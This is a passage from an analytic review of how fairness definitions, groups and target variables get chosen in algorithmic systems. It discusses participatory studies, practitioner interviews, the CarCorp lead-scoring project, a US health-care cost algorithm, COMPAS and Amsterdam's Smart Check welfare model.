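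Burda and van Otterloo (2026) avoided formulas in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* by turning six fairness definitions into 12 statements that people could agree or disagree with. Their 51 respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes and equalizing error rates. They were divided over statistical parity when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants.

Statements are easier to judge than formulas, but a respondent can agree with several statements that no model could satisfy together. Burda and van Otterloo use example data to show that the favoured metrics can conflict, so an employer would still have to choose between them. The survey is also small. If 70% of 51 randomly chosen people agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points.

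Statistical parity gets more support in some other research. Kandul and colleagues cite work by Srivastava and colleagues in which people's judgments about predictions of crime and cancer mostly matched simple metrics such as statistical parity. These mixed results suggest that preferences depend on the decision and on how researchers ask, so a lender shouldn't choose its metric based on a survey about something else.

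### Negotiating a metric

People who disagree could try to settle on a metric together. In *EARN Fairness*, 18 potential borrowers first ranked the eight metrics alone. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency, with two people ranking the last two equally. On average, they tolerated gaps of 9% between groups such as men and women, and 13% between combinations such as young women and older men. Only two people set the same tolerances throughout.

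The researchers then formed three teams of six, mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team for a unanimous decision. One person didn't attend.

- *Team 1* used majority votes to narrow the list, then split three against three. It agreed to test the model with conditional statistical parity, and to use counterfactual fairness when someone complains about a decision.
- *Team 2* went round the table presenting favourites, and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The members compromised on conditional statistical parity first, followed by counterfactual fairness and consistency.
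- *Team 3* held a debate in which a few people did much of the talking. It put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams reached agreement by keeping the metrics that both sides wanted, which is easy when nobody has to build a model that satisfies all those metrics. Team 1's version is still practical, because it combines a routine check on groups with an appeal for individuals.

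A good objection can also be lost when a team reaches agreement. Before the negotiation, one member of Team 2 had criticised conditional statistical parity, arguing that it isn't fair to compare only people with similar employment and credit histories because age affects those histories. The same objection applies to adjusting for income in the North and South districts. In the team session, this person proposed the compromise that put conditional statistical parity first.

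The teams contained only potential borrowers, and the researchers had already fixed the attributes and groups. A meeting between borrowers and a bank's head of credit, who could refuse to agree, might go very differently.

### Mixed development teams

Changing who develops the software can also bring in more perspectives. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, gave 27 pairs of software-engineering students 24 user stories for a bank's credit system. Eight of the stories promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One of the stories that threatened fairness would give extra scrutiny to applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. Each pair rated every story from 1 (don't build it) to 4 (high priority).

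In 13 of the pairs, at least one student was LGBTQIA+, and in the other 14 both were heterosexual. These are the average numbers of stories per pair:

| | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fair stories given top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky stories rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total in line with fairness | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair stories rejected or risky ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

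The title claims more than these numbers support. The totals differ by less than half a story out of 16, and Magalhães and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the sample was too small. The diverse pairs rejected more of the risky stories but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. The researchers asked about several kinds of diversity after the task and chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. Other differences between the groups could therefore explain the result.

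The averages also contain a small counting error. If each pair rated 16 stories, there should be 208 ratings from the 13 diverse pairs and 224 from the other 14, but the published figures imply 207 and 225. If the miscounted rating belongs in the last row of the table, the figures in that row become 2.23 and 2.21, and the diverse pairs' advantage there disappears.

The experiment's design limits its findings more than its small sample does. Three reviewers had decided in advance which stories were fair, so the experiment measures how closely students agreed with the reviewers. It can't show whether a mixed team would choose different groups or a different positive outcome, because no pair had to choose either.

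### Should decision subjects choose?

People who live with a decision can know things that its designers don't. Cheng and colleagues describe a proposal to change school starting times in Boston, which would have cut bus costs and was meant to improve racial equity. It failed for lack of public support. The designers had overlooked families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents who couldn't change their working hours. A better formula wouldn't have helped unless someone had thought to compare those families with others. The participant who protected applicants over 65 contributed to the credit model in the same way.

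Luo and colleagues add that people hold many ideas of fairness, that existing metrics miss some of them, and that the public's ideas often differ from those of AI experts. The studies support all three claims, but they don't show that the public is right when it disagrees with experts. The popularity of the switching test is a reason to be cautious about assuming that it is.

One objection to asking the public is that people disagree. Cheng and colleagues showed 12 participants 14 pairs of cases and asked which child the model should prioritise, if either. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other, but more than half gave the same answer on 11 of the pairs. Experts disagree too, and have split the Bank Marketing dataset by age in three incompatible ways.

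Someone still has to combine the participants' answers. Luo's team suggests in *I think this is fair* that developers could use the most popular pairings of attribute and metric, with the most common tolerance, but warns that this could reproduce society's biases. This approach could also ignore small groups. A rule that kept only popular criteria would probably have dropped the protection for applicants over 65, and few people of that age took part in the studies to argue for it.

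Another objection is that most people don't understand the metrics well enough to choose between them. Luo and colleagues' participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a multiple-choice test about fairness after writing their criteria. That is encouraging, but they took the test right after an hour and a half of individual help. In *I think this is fair*, nine of the 26 participants said that understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort.

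Researchers can mix up metrics too. Kandul and colleagues say that among job seekers who would find a job with coaching, 78% of white job seekers and 69% of Black job seekers were coached. Equal opportunity compares these shares. But they also say that 88% of all white job seekers got coaching and 69% both got it and found a job. Dividing 69 by 88 gives 78%, so the 78% is actually the share of coached white job seekers who found a job, which is what predictive parity compares. The figures for Black job seekers show the same mix-up.

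A lender could avoid much of this difficulty by instead asking borrowers which people a bank tends to treat badly and what a default would cost them, which they can answer without a formula. A data scientist could then propose a metric that fits their answers and show them cases that pass and fail. None of these studies tested that division of labour, but it would give borrowers a say in whether a loan is good for the person who gets it, a choice that Luo's studies left out.

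The most serious objection is that consultation may change nothing. In these studies, no bank, employer or county promised to use what participants chose. *I think this is fair* describes the choices as guidance for AI experts, who would still decide what to change in the model. A bank could pay people £15 each for their opinions, as Luo's team did, and advertise that it had consulted the public without changing its model.

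Cost is another reason for a bank to do very little. Individual sessions of 110 minutes with 500 borrowers would take more than 900 hours of a researcher's time, and Luo's team accepts that its method can't scale to that many people. Online tools would be cheaper, but people would lose the help that made the tasks manageable.

To give borrowers power over the result, the lender could promise beforehand to adopt the groups and outcomes they choose, or to publish its reasons for each one it rejects. Paying for more sessions wouldn't give them that power. An experiment could compare lenders that make this promise with lenders that only ask for opinions, and check whose models change.

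## Interviews, surveys and fieldwork: who decides inside organisations

Someone inside the bank chooses the groups and the positive outcome if borrowers don't. d'Aloisio and colleagues give both choices to a domain expert and a legal expert, and have a data scientist propose a metric that fits those choices. Researchers who have interviewed development teams or worked alongside them describe a much less orderly process.

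Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. Most were engineers, researchers or data scientists, two were managers, and none was a lawyer. The invitations didn't mention fairness, so the sample included some people with no particular interest in it. One participant said it was the first time he had heard of fairness.

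### Fairness as balanced data, or as accuracy

When the interviewers asked what fairness meant, 12 participants talked about the quality of the data, 10 about the model's behaviour and four about ethics. Many in the first group wanted balanced data, but a team still has to decide what to balance. One participant worried that a dataset had more patients than healthy people. Evening out those numbers would balance the outcome but not the groups, so the dataset could still consist entirely of men. Another participant wrote a requirement that a model should predict traffic equally consistently on all types of road. The groups there are types of road, much as they were Java libraries in MODNESS's test case.

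Few participants checked their models with a fairness metric. Boufaied and colleagues give two sets of counts:

| How participants checked fairness | First count | Second count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an explicit fairness metric | 3 | 2 |
| With ad hoc checks or not at all | 12 | 8 |
| With accuracy or another general performance measure | 11 | 16 |

Both columns add up to 26, so the counts seem to classify the same people differently. On either count, at most three participants used a metric such as statistical parity or equalised odds.

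One participant said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The model used by the lender with 400 applicants would pass that test because it is correct for 330 of them, or 82.5%. Yet it approves 40% of the men who won't repay and only 10% of the women who won't. Its accuracy would be the same if the men and women in the table were swapped, or if the lender named refusal as the positive outcome. Overall accuracy may appeal to people partly because they can use it without choosing groups or saying who benefits.

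Comparing accuracy between groups would be better, but it can also mislead. The lender's model is right about 90% of the women and 75% of the men, so it appears to serve women better, even though fewer of them get loans.

### Whom the teams consulted

Ten participants said their teams collected fairness requirements from stakeholders or experts. This could be a weekly meeting with a supervisor, a discussion with the client or a brainstorming session among staff. One data scientist met the finance department, and they agreed to leave customers' "special abilities" (probably disabilities) out of the model. Their agreement settled what information the model could use, but not which groups to compare.

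When the interviewers asked who interprets fairness requirements, nine participants named technical staff or domain experts, seven named teams that cut across departments, and four named managers. The first category combines software developers with domain experts, so we can't tell how often someone who understood the decision itself took part. The interviewers gave users as an example of stakeholders in their question, but none of the participants mention users in the answers that Boufaied and colleagues quote.

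Participants also disagreed within their own teams. One who worked on a chatbot said that fairness "took different meanings across team" and that there were no clear metrics. Written records could have exposed such disagreements, but 10 participants said their organisations didn't document fairness requirements. Another 11 documented them on shared platforms such as Jira or Google Drive. That may be an overcount, because one of the quoted examples is a web page that lists general documentation for the company's AI products.

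Participants usually favoured other goals when these competed with fairness. Sixteen left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines, and 16 put new features first. The participant with the most thorough process, a data science manager, used model cards, several fairness metrics and planning templates with a section for fairness. He still said that fairness would lose priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement. A developer whose project had no such requirement said there was no trade-off to make. These remarks give some support for writing fairness into the specification, although they don't show that teams would still meet a written requirement under deadline pressure.

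The interviews probably make practice look better than it is. When participants didn't know what fairness was, the interviewers explained it as the absence of discrimination by attributes such as race and gender, and gave examples. Some participants then gave fuller answers, but they may have been partly repeating the explanation. The interviewers also worded questions as if a process existed, for instance by asking how fairness concerns "are turned into requirements". None of the questions was about who had chosen the groups or the positive outcome.

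### How teams chose groups in 2019, and what has changed

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) asked about the groups more directly in an older study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies and surveyed 267 people in the industry. Several teams chose what to test by meeting and trying to imagine everything that could go wrong, which limited them to problems that somebody in the room could think of. A developer of image-captioning software knew that it failed to recognise celebrities from some countries, but couldn't collect better pictures of Taiwanese stars because nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

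A technical director said people start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender, but the groups should depend on the problem. For software that marks essays, the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. In the survey, 62% of those asked said help identifying relevant groups would be very or extremely useful.

If a team missed a group, customer complaints could get it added. One engineer expected to learn about unfairness only when "someone raises hell online". Complaints give people outside the company a say, but they favour groups with many users who are vocal. They are also little use to a refused borrower, who usually can't see how the lender treated anyone else.

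A lack of data further limited which groups teams could choose. Teams that made software for American schools usually couldn't collect data on pupils' race or gender because of privacy law and school policies. Some tried to use figures for whole schools or regions instead, but soon gave up for lack of time. A team working on automated hiring built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was unreliable.

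Business priorities also mattered. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees said their employers didn't generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time.

Some teams questioned the outcome itself. One image-captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". This removed the error by removing the distinction, which is reasonable for captions but not for a hospital that needs to find a doctor. A web-search team tried to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men, but found in user studies that many people disliked the idea of the company manipulating results. Comparing error rates could not have settled this disagreement between the team and those users about what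 a good result was.

The same difficulties appeared three years later in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), by Madaio, Egede and colleagues. Practitioners had trouble identifying the most relevant stakeholders and demographic groups, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

Since then, toolkits and templates have become easier to find, and some laws now specify the groups, as New York City's does for certain hiring tools. Yet only one of Boufaied and colleagues' participants is quoted as using Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit. In the 2019 survey, 23% of the roughly 70 people asked said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics. That share is higher than the two or three out of 26 in 2025, but it doesn't show a decline, because the samples differ. The survey reached people through the researchers' contacts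 at more than 40 companies and through social media and online groups, and respondents' earlier answers determined whether they saw this question. Most of the later participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people and had volunteered for interviews about AI in general.

Chatbots have also given teams new ways to define groups. One of the 2025 participants sent a chatbot the same query on behalf of Christians and Muslims, and called the chatbot fair if the results were equal. The participant's team also rephrased its queries many times and picked the versions where sensitive attributes affected the chatbot's answers less. This is sensible if the team is choosing instructions for the finished product, but it is fairness hacking if the team is choosing test questions.

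The way a tool presents its results can influence the choice too. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), 24 machine-learning practitioners chose between three programs that detect toxic comments. They saw overall accuracy first, then results for comments that mentioned particular groups, and then the effect of swapping words such as "gay" and "white" within a sentence. They considered different programs fair depending on whether they were looking at group or individual metrics. When they could make up their own tests, some drew on personal experience. The task shows people choosing, which interviews seldom do. However, the participants had no client or deadline, and the researchers had already chosen the toxic label as the outcome to study.

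### How a good lead became a credit score above 500

In most projects, the team settles the outcome when it chooses the target variable, which is what the model should predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed that choice from inside a company. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet business, which they call DataVector, and conducted more than 50 interviews there.

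A subsidiary, CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. It sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The definition of a good lead then changed several times.

1. *A lead that brings the dealer business.* Some staff judged leads by salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team could all agree that a good lead brought in business, and narrowed this down to someone who could get finance.
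2. *A lead that a particular dealer would finance.* Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.
3. *A lead with a high credit score.* Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information. They urged the company to collect it, but dealers had little reason to provide it. CarCorp did have approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and hoped to predict the rest.
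4. *A lead with a credit score above 500.* The scores came from several suppliers in ranges that overlapped, such as 476 to 525 and 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance. They based this on market research and, to some extent, on word of mouth. Two classes were also far easier to work with than a patchwork of ranges.

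The last definition didn't work either. Many leads had credit scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and the models separated them little better than chance. Adding free tax data didn't help. The team considered buying better data but couldn't tell in advance whether it would help, and two months later the company halted the project. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of low credit score from another. By then he was explaining the failure in terms of credit scores, which were a stand-in for the original aim of giving dealers better leads.

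Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the system. Each change had a practical reason, but the changes affected who might hear from a dealer. Most people would have had some chance with matching, but with the cut-off CarCorp would have discarded everyone the model placed below 500, including people some dealer would have financed.

Matching is not necessarily the fairer choice, because a matching model would have learned from dealers' past decisions and repeated any prejudice in them, whereas the cut-off might have introduced dealers to customers they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas conclude that the better choice depends on whether the company cares more about giving each person the best chance of a loan or about correcting dealers' biases. CarCorp's staff chose between the two without considering this question.

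A fairness metric might not have led them to the question. Suppose dealers would finance 100 of the men and 100 of the women, but only 90 of those men and 60 of those women have scores above 500. A model that predicts the scores perfectly passes those 90 men and 60 women on to the dealers. The equal opportunity gap is zero if the analyst takes the credit score as the ground truth, and 30 points if the analyst uses the dealers' decisions instead.

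In this account, nobody asks whether a call from a dealer is good for someone with poor credit. A lead counted as good if it benefited the dealer, and therefore CarCorp. If somebody had later tested the model for bias, they would probably have treated "above 500" as the positive outcome, because that was the label in the data.

### Making do with the data at hand

CarCorp was one company with one failed project, but other data scientists tell similar stories. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare. They asked how each had picked a target variable in a past project, then gave them an invented project to reason about. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever is available, and Guerdan and colleagues found five ways of doing it:

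| Strategy | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Copy a target from an earlier project | Predict whether applicants' average college grade will be above 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Combine several measures | Define "academic work ethic" as the gap between students' grades and the grades their test scores would predict |
| Swap one target for another | Predict kidney disease instead of heart disease as a complication of diabetes, because heart disease was hard to predict |
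| Use a cheap stand-in and check it against better data | Judge reading ability by an early lesson in a maths program, then compare the results with the few test scores available |
| Refine the definition case by case | Revise the rules for identifying diseases in pets 20 to 30 times with a vet's help |

Any of these can change who is privileged. Suppose two students have the same test scores, but one has a job after school and gets lower grades. The combined measure would score that student lower on work ethic. If one group of diabetics mostly develops heart disease and another mostly develops kidney disease, swapping the target moves help from the first group to the second. (The swap in the interview was made to demonstrate a new method, and the data scientist said they would be stricter in a clinic.) Copying an earlier team's target has the same weakness as using a toolkit's default groups,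 because either may have been chosen for another purpose.

Guerdan and colleagues also list five criteria the data scientists used to judge a target: whether it captured the intended concept, was predictable, was simple, needed few resources and worked in other places. Fairness isn't on the list. The main interview questions didn't cover it, so its absence is weak evidence that the data scientists ignored it. But they evidently didn't often give it as a reason for keeping or dropping a target.

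The participants were stricter about how well a model predicted its target than about whether the target captured the right concept. One used a fixed minimum of 0.7 for the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. No such score exists for the second standard, and several participants relaxed it when that made a project simpler or cheaper. Another participant dropped a more complete measure of student engagement because engineers and product managers didn't trust it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features.

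Guerdan and colleagues nevertheless defend this way of working. They say that making data scientists define the whole problem before they train a model would be like blindfolding them. One participant had used the usual accuracy measure for an essay-marking program and found that the program almost never gave the top mark. Some students were submitting an essay dozens of times to try to get a perfect score, so the team switched to a measure that gave them a chance of getting one. The team might never have noticed the problem if it had only planned on paper.

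This is a serious objection to tools such as MODNESS, which expect experts to write the definition before anyone opens a dataset. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams instead set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, so that they can change the target without gradually lowering their standards. A team could add fairness to the criteria and, each time it changed the target, check whom the new version selects and leaves out. At CarCorp, the team would have had to do that check when the analysts proposed the cut-off of 500, which at the time looked like a way to tidy up the data.

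### What people remember and what an observer sees

Interviews can easily miss a moment like that. If asked a year later how they had chosen the target, CarCorp's staff might have said that lenders rely on credit scores, which is true but leaves out the missing dealer data and the overlapping ranges. Participants may also exaggerate their efforts, since few people want to tell a researcher that they ignored discrimination. Boufaied and colleagues acknowledge this risk and couldn't check their interpretations with participants, because none agreed to further contact.

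The sample can also make the industry look better than it is. Holstein and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated, and many people they approached refused to take part for fear of bad publicity or revealing trade secrets. If even the motivated teams had trouble choosing groups, the others probably did no better, though they may have had different problems.

An observer inside a company depends less on people's memories than an interviewer does. Passi and Barocas could record the discussion about whether to buy data as it happened. But they describe one project, from 2017, that never reached the public. They say they saw similar dynamics in other projects at DataVector, which is some evidence that the project was typical of the company. It doesn't show that banks or hospitals work the same way, since regulators there may insist on more formal decisions. There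 is little recent fieldwork of this kind to compare with the interviews, so we know much more about what teams say they do than about how they choose.

### What became of the three experts

The meeting with the finance department is the closest any participant quoted by Boufaied and colleagues came to the first step in d'Aloisio and colleagues' workflow. Legal expertise has a mostly peripheral role in these accounts. One developer relied on a "regulatory person" to prepare an ethics document. At CarCorp, the law determined which credit data the company could obtain, but the account of how the company defined a good lead mentions no lawyer.

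The other two roles were partly reversed at CarCorp. The business analysts supplied the numerical cut-off, which the workflow would leave to a data scientist. The data scientists ruled out the outcome that the business side had chosen, saying there wasn't enough information on dealers' decisions. Neither group overstepped, because each knew about what it was deciding. But each made a decision that belongs to the other in the workflow, and nobody was responsible for asking what those decisions meant for borrowers.

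Domain experts can contribute a great deal when they stay involved. The vet who helped to define pet diseases looked at animals that the current rules had misclassified, and the data scientist changed the rules after each round. An expert who approves a definition at the start and then leaves has much less influence. At CarCorp, such an expert would have approved "a lead that the dealer will finance" without ever seeing the number 500.

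## Deployed systems whose definition of bias was disputed

CarCorp halted its project before the cut-off of 500 affected any car buyers. Other systems were used on people, including a US health-care algorithm, the COMPAS risk score and a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam. In these three cases, outsiders got enough data to work out what a different definition of bias would have shown.

### Cost in place of illness

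US hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues cite industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million people a year. They examined one typical product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

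A place in the programme is clearly the positive outcome here. The problem was the ground truth, because the developer had trained the software to predict what patients' care would cost, although its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

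Obermeyer and colleagues chose the groups. They counted anyone who identified as Black in the hospital's records as Black, separately analyzed anyone else who identified with another race, such as Hispanic, and counted the remaining patients as White. They acknowledge that this method rules out studying combinations of racial and ethnic identities.

Their main test was calibration, which asks whether the same score means the same thing in both groups:

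E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

R is the score and Y is what happened to the patient, so E[Y | R, Black] is the average Y for Black patients with that score. The formula does not specify which outcome Y should be. With illness as Y, the software did not satisfy the formula. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

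With cost as Y, the same score can look fair, because a model that predicts costs well gives equal scores to people who will cost the same. Black and White patients with the same costs aren't equally ill, because the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care. In their data, Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year and had 1.90 active conditions, or about $4,400 per condition. White patients cost $7,540 and had 1.20, or about $6,300 per condition. This comparison is rough, because some conditions cost far more to treat than others.

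Under statistical parity, the software would have appeared biased against White patients instead. Black patients made up 12% of the patient-years in the data but 18% of the programme. If the hospital had audited the software the way New York City audits hiring tools, White patients would have had an impact ratio of about 0.61, well under four-fifths.

| What the analyst compares | Result | Who seems worse off |
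| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the programme with share of patient-years | Black patients: 18% and 12% | White patients |
| Later costs at the same score | Similar, if the model predicts costs well | Neither |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | Black patients 4.8, White patients 3.8 | Black patients |

The first row is misleading because Black patients in this hospital were sicker on average, so they should make up a larger share of a programme for the sickest than they do of all patients.

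According to Obermeyer and colleagues, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. NIHCM, a US health-care foundation, describes a simulation that replaced patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the marginal patients were equally healthy. People often read the figures as the effect of training the software on illness instead of cost, but the researchers tested models with other targets separately. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the gap was, and a retrained model wouldn't necessarily select the same patients.

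*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) provides more recent evidence on the choice of target. It compares Black and White patients using AEq, a measure based on how well a model can learn from each group. Among patients whom a model marked as high-risk, the groups differed by 0.47 when the target was total cost. When the target was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among lower-risk patients, significant differences remained. Changing the target seems to have helped most among the top-ranked patients, from whom the hospital filled its programme.

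Counting conditions has weaknesses too. It gives high blood pressure the same weight as cancer and misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at laboratory results. For example, Black patients had an average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, of 6.4%, against 5.9% for White patients. A deeper problem is that the sickest patients may not be the ones whom extra care helps most. The health systems assumed they were, because estimating each patient's benefit is much harder than predicting illness.

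After publishing, the researchers offered developers free help with removing bias from health-care algorithms.

### Two correct calculations about COMPAS

The ground truth was hardly in dispute when the news organisation ProPublica accused the COMPAS score of racial bias in 2016. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and a low score is the positive outcome for the defendant.

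ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where its definitions came from. The racial categories were the sheriff's. ProPublica took the rest largely from Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because Northpointe's guide for practitioners used that period. It counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because the guide said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. These are its counts for defendants with two years of data:

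| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica began with the defendants who were not arrested again. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group as higher risk (45%), almost twice the rate for white defendants (349 of 1,488, or 23%).

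Northpointe compared Black and white defendants who had the same risk rating. Among those rated higher risk, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) were arrested again. On this comparison, a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and the small difference suggests that COMPAS was, if anything, slightly lenient towards Black defendants. The low ratings suggest the same, since 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants with a low rating were arrested again.

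ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations are both correct, and both count the 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated higher risk. ProPublica divided these numbers by everyone in each group who wasn't arrested again, which gives 45% and 23%. Northpointe's comparison divides them by everyone in each group rated higher risk, which gives 37% and 41%. The results conflict because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again. When base rates differ, the two metrics can't both show parity unless the predictions are perfect in some respect.

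The choice between the two definitions depends on whose question matters more. A judge who reads a score of 8 needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway, and is little reassured by the accuracy of other people's scores.

Northpointe's standard looks less favourable to the company if the groups are men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. That gap of about 14 points is more than three times the racial gap among higher-risk defendants, although the category here is narrower, covering only scores of 8 to 10. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The data could have supported a complaint on women's behalf by Northpointe's own measure, but the public argument was about race.

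The dispute also focused on two races, Black and white. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) was written partly to remedy the lack of interest in Hispanic defendants, and presents evidence that a widely used risk tool had a disparate impact on them. ProPublica's regression, by contrast, had found that Hispanic defendants were less likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age and criminal history who had the same record of later arrests. Both findings can be right, because a regression that adjusts for people's records measures something different from a comparison of whole groups.

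The measured disparity also depends on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk, compared with twice as likely with the lower cut-off. As in Scanlan's exam example, the ratio may have risen because fewer defendants get the rating, so the stricter label isn't necessarily less fair.

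Both sides knew only who had been arrested again, not who had actually committed another crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle which found that people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested if they were Black, because the police concentrated on certain areas. Suppose that 35 of Broward's 349 white defendants in the "higher risk, not arrested again" row, or one in ten, did reoffend without getting caught, and that no Black defendants did. The white reoffending rate in Northpointe's comparison would rise from 59% to 63%, and the gap between the groups would vanish.

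More data can make this problem worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because the police there catch a larger share of offenders. But a model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and so give them a worse score. The researchers prove that when a model predicts a stand-in for the true outcome, such as arrests for crime, leaving out a feature with a linear effect in the model improves predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the model's other information, the feature is related to the stand-in and the true outcome in opposite directions. A developer can check how the feature is related to arrests in the data, but has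 to make an assumption about how it is related to crime.

ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported a processing mistake in the files built to study reoffending within two years. If such a mistake leaves the wrong number of reoffenders in the data, it distorts Northpointe's comparison more than ProPublica's, because ProPublica compared false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. By then, a growing number of studies were using these files to test definitions of fairness.

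### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's officials knew about such disputes before they built a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers there read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the model with the city's cooperation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

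The city regarded an investigation of someone who had done nothing wrong as the harm to be shared out equally. Its metric was the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who turn out to have done nothing wrong, because it thought that metric was too concerned with efficiency. The choice made a large difference to how the first version of the model looked:

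| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the model would pass on the city's metric and fail on the first and third rows. The city was stricter and took the 4-point gap seriously because it meant that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

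The city's metric shows a smaller gap than the third row because of its denominator:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that had done nothing wrong

The published rates imply that the second factor was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. A group with many faulty applications has fewer people who can be wrongly flagged, so its false positive share can be low even if the model flags a large share of those people. This would be reasonable if the labels were reliable, but they came from past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling was open to interpretation. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrongly flagged people would have counted as correctly flagged, and the metric would have understated the harm.

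An investigation may not always be bad for the person investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since overpaid benefits have to be repaid. An early check could spare an applicant who made an honest mistake a large bill later. As with the Ontario college's warning flag, the same result could help one person and harm another.

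### What the welfare clients advised

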